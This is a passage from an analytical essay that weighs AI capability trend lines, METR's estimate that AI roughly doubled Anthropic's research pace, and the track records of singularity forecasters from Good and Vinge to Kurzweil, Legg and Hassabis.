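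Naam compares the benchmark with internal company records. He estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for vague instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If those ratios stayed fixed they would matter little, since a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months on the faster trend. Naam's stronger point is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Part of this may be because staff give better models harder and vaguer jobs, which lowers the success rate at any given length. Benchmarks avoid this effect by using a fixed set of tasks.

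Other tests on real work support Naam's view of the present level. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI gave six leading models work that Epoch's staff do, and none met the standard expected of an employee. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, the exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can check. But METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

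A trend over time also doesn't show what drives it. *METR Time Horizons* argues that if the recent speed-up came from companies rapidly increasing reinforcement learning, it can last only as long as they can keep doing so, which may not be much more than another year. Kurzweil would expect a new method to take over at that point, but the trend line doesn't show whether one will be ready.

### Exponential, faster exponential or hyperbola

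Greenblatt's doubling times fell from 185 days to 135 in a year. If they keep shrinking by the same ratio each year, as on a double exponential, they will be 99 days in 2026 and 72 in 2027. If they shrink by the same amount each year, as on a hyperbola, they will be 85 and 35 days, and the horizon will become infinite early in 2028. The doubling times estimated for 2026 are between three and a half and four months, longer than on either curve. These estimates are too rough to rule out further acceleration, but they fit a steeper exponential at least as well.

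In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested for acceleration more carefully. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola with a singularity at a finite date, to each of four measures of capability, including METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale. It then refitted each curve to the early data only and scored its predictions for the following months. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. The best description overall was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the older ones. On the METR measure, the two lines correspond to one exponential followed by a faster one.

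Several continuously accelerating curves predicted individual measures almost as well, so Epoch's researchers could not settle on a growth rate. They found no acceleration on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that a model must solve in five attempts without tools. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

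Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI ability on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree does on a thermometer. Without such a scale, whether progress looks exponential depends on the measure as much as on the AI. METR's time horizon rises exponentially, but its logarithm rises in a straight line, and the data don't establish either as the true measure of ability.

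A hyperbola seems safer from this objection, because a quantity that becomes infinite at some date is still infinite after anyone takes its logarithm. But an infinite value need not be dramatic for METR's time horizon. Kwa and colleagues remark that a future AI could technically have an infinite horizon. It would only have to succeed at least half the time on every task that people can do, however long. If AI ever does this, its horizon must become infinite at a finite date while its ability stays finite. A hyperbola in this chart would show that AI was catching up with people on long tasks, but not whether it then went on to surpass them.

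### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The idea of an intelligence explosion rests on the claim that AI can help to improve AI, which it is now said to be doing. The best evidence on one company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

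They based the figure on Anthropic's capability index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggests that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with the leaders, and a company that closes a gap accelerates even if the frontier does not. The 1.9 also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI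 in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump and no change in the rate.

METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. On its main estimate, the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and would have reached only about 1.2 without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, conclude that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. The two findings are partly compatible, because companies can also spend more on staff and on computers for running experiments, which do not count as training computation.

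Other indicators of the speed-up are weaker. In informal polls, some Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents gave them little thought and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Thomas Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Under standard economic models, this implies that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, a researcher's output has more than doubled. Colleagues at METR disagreed, and an AI coding assistant can easily write more lines than a person would to do the same job.

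Even if the pace of progress has doubled, that alone does not show which curve progress is following. The table shows three possible futures that start from today's doubled pace, measured in units of progress at the old pace.

| Total progress, in years at the old pace | After 1 year | After 18 months | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace stays at double | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
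| Pace doubles again every year | 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Pace doubles after every 2 units of progress | 2 | 4 | infinite | – |

If each unit of progress multiplies the length of task that models can do by a fixed factor, the first row is a faster exponential, the second a double exponential and the third a hyperbola. The third row has the kind of feedback Yudkowsky described in the 1990s. All three curves agree for the first year, and the second and third still agree after 18 months. METR measured only one change of pace. Distinguishing the curves would require evidence that the pace changed again and that earlier gains caused the change.

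METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop faster progress over the next twelve months, though it said its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times. Thorstad's evidence from human research left open whether improvements in AI add research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative on the matter. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing it would risk giving others a road map for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He also said that AI was speeding up research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who found the report "missing too much" to be convincing.

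There is less evidence about Anthropic's rivals. The chart Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model, the source of Naam's nine-minute figure, covers a single period, so it cannot show a change of pace. OpenAI has month-by-month records, but they measure the length of the tasks its AI can complete, not how fast the company improves its models. Frequent releases are also poor evidence, because a company that publishes small improvements more often appears to be advancing faster even when it is not. To account for this, Epoch's researchers filled in the days between releases in some of their tests.

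Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still gives a reason to take the possibility of feedback seriously. He reports that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. AI can help find an algorithm much faster than it can help build a chip factory, so it can more easily accelerate growth that comes from algorithms. Kaplan also calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. If experiments are the scarce input, a company that can run a million copies of an AI researcher still has to choose which few of their ideas to try. Moravec had made a similar point about his ten researchers with enormous computers. Kaplan's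 data do not establish which curve the growth follows, because the loss falls steadily while capability also depends on other things. They show that nobody could have forecast the past few years from computation alone.

### The case that institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the shape of these curves matters less than people think. They accept that AI is transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they deny that this must end in superintelligence or that capability will determine how fast society changes. They expect human and organisational change to set that pace, so they call for institutional reform and more work on making society resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence.

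Their argument revives More's 2002 reply to Kurzweil that businesses had taken decades to reorganise around computers, and it now has more evidence. Kapoor and his co-authors describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. METR found such a gap in its tests of judgement, as did Epoch in its tests of office work. If most valuable work is open-ended, a trend line based on checkable tasks will overstate AI's effects on the economy.

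The argument is weaker for AI research itself. AI companies are in the same position as the chip designers in Kurzweil's answer to More. They can train the next model without waiting for customers to reorganise, and many of their tasks, such as making a program run faster, are easy to check. Institutions still affect the pace more directly, since investors decide how much to spend and governments could restrict training. But the delay that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe would not by itself prevent a feedback loop inside a laboratory. Whether such a loop develops depends on the open-ended part of research, such as choosing which question to pursue, where progress is hardest to measure. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on such tasks, and that researchers need to do much more work to understand why.

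## How the dated forecasts stand in December 2026

In November 2026 some AI company leaders began to say that the singularity had started. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Silicon Valley's leaders see a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026), but also urged the industry to stop assuming that it was inevitable.

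Good, Moravec, Vinge, More and Kurzweil each put a date on something more specific than rapid change. By late 2026 AI could do some things that no person had managed. Working with Anthropic's model Claude, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and computers have since checked every step of the proof. But when Epoch AI tried models on its own office work, none did it to an employee's standard.

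### The older dates and their wording

In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No machine came close by 2000, so the forecast failed. A forecaster who gives odds just above even should be wrong nearly half the time, so one miss doesn't show that the odds were unreasonable. No machine meets Good's definition in 2026 either. It requires a machine to far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, so a model that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis but cannot do an analyst's job does not qualify.

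Moravec's hardware forecast has come true. He expected $1,000 to buy 100 million MIPS, his estimate of the brain's power, in the 2020s. A thousand dollars in 1998 had the buying power of about $1,950 in January 2025, close to the list price of the new RTX 5090 graphics card, which can perform 105 trillion calculations per second, or 105 million MIPS. This comparison slightly overstates his accuracy, since the card reaches full speed only on work that it can split into thousands of parallel parts. Even so, his forecast was accurate to within a year or two over 27 years.

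The humanlike machines that Moravec expected at that price did not arrive with it. By Kaplan's account, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but a single RTX 5090 would need about 300 years to perform even a hundredth of that number. Companies made AI capable by buying enormous numbers of chips. In the 1970s Moravec had assumed a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, which describes the AI industry of 2026 better than the household computer he later assumed instead.

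Vinge wrote in 1993 about the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." It did not happen before 2005, and the later limit is four years away. His abstract predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. That prediction is hard to judge, because someone could argue that the necessary chips and training methods existed in 2023 even though nobody had yet used them to create such an intelligence.

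Vinge also distinguished two grades of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind that runs much faster. Strong superhumanity differs from ours in kind, as a human mind differs from a dog's, which would gain no human insight from a thousand years of thinking. The AI systems of 2026 fit neither description well. They work faster than people and surpass nearly everyone at some mathematics, but they lack the all-round human ability that even the weak grade assumes. A better match is another route he described, in which people and computers work together so closely that the users count as superhumanly intelligent. Alpöge's work with Claude is perhaps the nearest case so far. But Vinge regarded an intellectual runaway as the essence of the singularity, and METR's finding that one company's pace had doubled falls well short of that.

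His warning sign was a levelling-off of hardware performance in the early 2000s, caused by design problems. Processor clock speeds did stall around 2005, but because of heat. Anyone who gave up on his forecast then would have missed the progress that parallel chips later made possible.

More's range was "not earlier than 2020 and probably not later than 2100", with a best guess around mid-century. The surge he forecast would lead to agelessness, superintelligence and deliberate self-alteration. Only the lower limit can be tested so far, and it held. An eighty-year range is hard to get wrong, but More and Kurzweil also record two of More's opinions that are easier to check. He doubted that hardware as powerful as the brain would immediately lead to superhuman intelligence, and on Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power he was right. He also thought it fairly likely that people would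 achieve very long lives before superintelligence. That order now looks wrong, because AI has advanced far more since 2002 than treatments for ageing.

### The 2029 bet

Kurzweil now uses his best-known date, 2029, for a larger claim. In 2002 he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by that year. In April 2026 he told a conference in San Francisco that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest, although people might disagree about its definition, the Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, AGI means matching or surpassing people in every intellectual field, according to Sarosiek (2025) in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, so a machine could pass the Turing test without being AGI in this sense.

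The $20,000 bet with Mitchell Kapor concerns only the test. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. Three judges each spend two hours exchanging text messages with each of four candidates, a computer and three people. The people may not have any help from AI, and all four candidates may invent their life stories. Each judge decides whether each candidate is human, and the computer must fool at least two of the three judges. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. If no computer has passed both parts by the end of 2029, Kapor wins.

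Even a computer that the judges could not tell from a person could fail the ranking test. It would finish in the top two of four about half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count in its favour. The rules require at least three trials in each session but don't say how many the computer must pass. A committee has to settle such details, with one member from each side and a third whom those two choose.

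Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, posted the bet as a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where in October 2025 users gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning. The estimate seems reasonable, because sustained conversation is one of the things language models do best and developers still have three years to prepare one for the contest.

### The 2045 date and the steps towards it

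Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045 cannot be proved wrong for another nineteen years, but his 2024 book includes predictions that people can check sooner. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* lists two. Kurzweil expects programs trained on a person's messages and photographs to become convincing digital copies of that person towards the end of this decade, and tiny robots to enter the brain through its capillaries and link it to AI in the 2030s. The article also reports his prediction that human intelligence will have grown a millionfold by 2045.

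He has also described the merger in a way that doesn't require robots. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he said that people had already put language and purpose into a machine, and called this "a way of us expanding who we are". If that counts as merging, the prediction has already come true, and would remain true even if nobody ever linked a brain to a computer. The 2045 forecast can be tested only if it is taken to require both the physical link and the factor of a million.

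His forecasts about ageing have slipped by 21 years since 2001. They concern when medicine will add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year, so that a person who keeps up with it need not die of old age. In 2001 he expected this within ten years, according to Luu's *Futurist predictions*. In 2016 he gave the date as 2029, in the 2024 book as around 2030 for diligent people, and in April 2026 as 2032.

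His own figures don't show acceleration either. In 2001 he wrote that longevity was growing by almost half a year every year, and in 2026 he said that people get back four months for each year they live. He may have measured the two differently, but under a law of accelerating returns the number should have risen. Luu adds that the 2001 figure was too high. American life expectancy was growing by about 0.2 years a year at the time, and the world's by about 0.3, largely because poorer countries were catching up. Sarosiek complains that the 2024 book doesn't satisfactorily explain such misses.

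### Grading the predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains enough predictions for specific years to give him a track record. He graded those for 2009 himself. Early in 2010 he counted 108 and judged 102 of them correct or essentially correct, according to John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). In the full analysis he published that October, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he counted 147 predictions from the same book.

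Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, doubted such ratings and recruited volunteers. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013), nine people graded 172 statements on a five-point scale from true to false, and a separate group did the same through the volunteering site Youtopia. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 34 assessors and 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot reported the results in *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

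| Grader | Statements | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Much of the gap between Kurzweil's assessment and the volunteers' comes from how each read his words. He had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He accepted the prediction of displays that project images onto the eye because a few such products existed. Since the book had made its predictions for decades rather than years, he also counted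 as essentially correct anything he expected within the next few years.

Grades also depend on how compound predictions are counted. The book says that intelligent roads are in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads are still mostly conventional. This is false if counted as one prediction and half right if counted as two, although the correct half required no foresight. A grader who requires every part of a compound prediction to be right will give low marks even to a good forecaster. If each of three independent parts has a 60 per cent chance of being right, all three will be right only 22 per cent of the time. Luu, who graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia, found 7 per cent accurate.

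None of these percentages measures skill, because nobody knows how a sensible guesser would have scored. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* instructed volunteers to ignore how trivial a statement was, so "People will breathe oxygen" would have counted as true. Rennie points out that Kurzweil's celebrated 1990 forecast of an online society described something the French already had in Minitel, a national network of home terminals. Armstrong nevertheless thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance for predictions this specific. He considered Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own record. Other futurists also grade themselves highly. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, one gives full marks to 66 per cent of an earlier set of forecasts and nearly full marks to another 22 per cent.

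Comparing 2009 with 2019 is more informative, because the book, the organiser and the scale were the same. The share of true statements fell from 42 to 24 per cent when the forecasts reached twenty years ahead instead of ten. All the assessors agreed that five statements were false, and these mostly concerned virtual reality, such as touch-based environments good enough to replace a visit. One failed prediction, that most teaching would take place at a distance, came true in many countries a few months later. Exponential growth in computing had made remote teaching possible, but schools adopted it because a pandemic had closed their buildings.

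A reader of Armstrong's results noticed in 2020 that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but predicted software much better. Speech recognition and live translation, for example, had arrived late but broadly as he described. The pattern has become clearer since. In 2026, Kurzweil's predictions about AI look fairly good and his predictions about medicine look poor, though he based both on the same law of accelerating returns.

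### The right year for the wrong reason

Even if human-level AI arrives in 2029, that will not confirm Kurzweil's reasoning for the date. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in about 2023 and researchers to finish reverse-engineering the brain by 2029. He called that timetable conservative. By January 2025 the hardware was between five and nine years behind his formula, and nobody has reverse-engineered a human brain. Neuroscientists correctly told him at the time that no one had more than the faintest idea how to do it.

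Developers instead trained neural networks on huge quantities of text. Kurzweil deserves some credit for predicting in 1999 that neural networks would do much of the world's computing by 2019, but he expected brain scans to supply their design. He also expected the necessary computing to become cheap, whereas companies obtained it early by spending far more. If the date turns out to be right, it will be because this extra spending roughly made up for price-performance falling short of his forecast.

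The arrival of human-level AI by 2029 would be only weak evidence for the law of accelerating returns. If the law made that outcome 60 per cent likely, and the rival explanation, heavy investment in large neural networks, made it 50 per cent likely, a reader who had considered the two explanations equally probable would raise the law's probability only to about 55 per cent. Measurements of price-performance are much stronger evidence because the two explanations predict different trends, and the doubling time has lengthened, whereas the law predicts that it should have shrunk.

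Luu similarly criticizes Kurzweil for extending the curve of computing growth without asking what produced it. When Kurzweil was forecasting ever-faster growth, engineers already expected transistors to stop getting faster as they shrank, and universities were teaching undergraduates about the problem.

### Forecasts from 2026

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has a date close to Kurzweil's and a better account of how AI would reach human level. According to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, he accepted after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 2001 that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades, and in 2011 he publicly gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028. He expected models to be trained on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, which is what developers went on to do. Because Legg drew on Kurzweil's book,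 their similar dates are not independent support for either forecast.

In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg defines minimal AGI as AI that can do the cognitive tasks that most people can do. Full AGI, which he expects three to six years later, can also manage exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. To qualify as minimal AGI under his test, a system must pass a wide range of typical human tasks, and then teams with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point. In September 2026 he said it was premature to declare AGI achieved, as some executives had, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

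Between January and October 2026, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, moved the middle of his forecast range for human-level AI about five years closer. Marcus, in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, compares Hassabis's January estimate of five to ten years with one from a few months later, 2030 plus or minus a year. In October Hassabis said two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

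| Forecaster | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, April 2026 | AGI | 2029 at the latest |
| Legg, September 2026 | Minimal AGI | 50% chance by 2028 |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | AI with every human cognitive ability | 2031–2036 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with every human cognitive ability | 2028–2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, June 2026 | AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

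The panel's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical questions. Each figure is a median, conditional on the milestone arriving this century. To reach it, an AI would have to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile, a much higher bar than Legg's minimal AGI.

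Different definitions cannot explain the gap between the panel's forecast and Hassabis's, however, because his standard is at least as high as the panel's and his date is about twenty years earlier. In January he required an AI that could invent a theory as Einstein did or a new style of art as Picasso did, and that could also control a body. Proving an existing conjecture was not enough, so the Riemann proof would not qualify.

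There are reasons to discount both. Hassabis runs an AI company, and he has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and the public take the technology seriously. The panel answered in April and May, before the mathematics results of the summer and autumn, and similar forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of progress.

### Trend lines against expert caution

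*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. What they promised within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

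The largest errors concerned mathematics. In a survey of more than a thousand AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so the forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd had given a 7 per cent chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He had also predicted a score of 32 per cent for AI on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent in September. Marcus, who prefers Hassabis's slower estimate and expects no AGI this decade, had in 2025 dismissed an optimistic forecast about AI and mathematics as "pure fantasy".

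The cautious forecasters were often extrapolating trends too, so the results don't show that extrapolation beats expert caution. Most members of the institute's panel expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. Starting from o3's 22 minutes in April 2025, METR's long-run rate of doubling every seven months gives 2.7 hours by December 2026, close to the panel's figure. Doubling every four months gives nearly 12 hours. Todd predicted six hours, about halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale.

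He says he often compromised in this way because in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace of the previous year would last. Models passed three hours in April 2026, and in October he thought they were on track to reach six hours by the end of the year. On that measure the compromise may prove more accurate than both trend lines, but on FrontierMath everyone underestimated the pace of progress. A forecaster could not have known from past data which stretch of the curve to extend.

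Eighteen months is also a short test, and spending on AI was growing very quickly during it. Extrapolation works best over short periods and for quantities that people already measure, such as benchmark scores. Kurzweil extended his trends over twenty years to clothing, medicine and virtual reality, and about a quarter of the resulting forecasts were right.

Cautious forecasts did better on the economy, where most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on output or employment by now. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania therefore separates the prediction that AI would improve very quickly, which has clearly come true, from the prediction that it would transform the world, which has not come true so far. Vinge, More and Kurzweil all predicted a transformed world, so the benchmark scores alone do not fulfil their forecasts.
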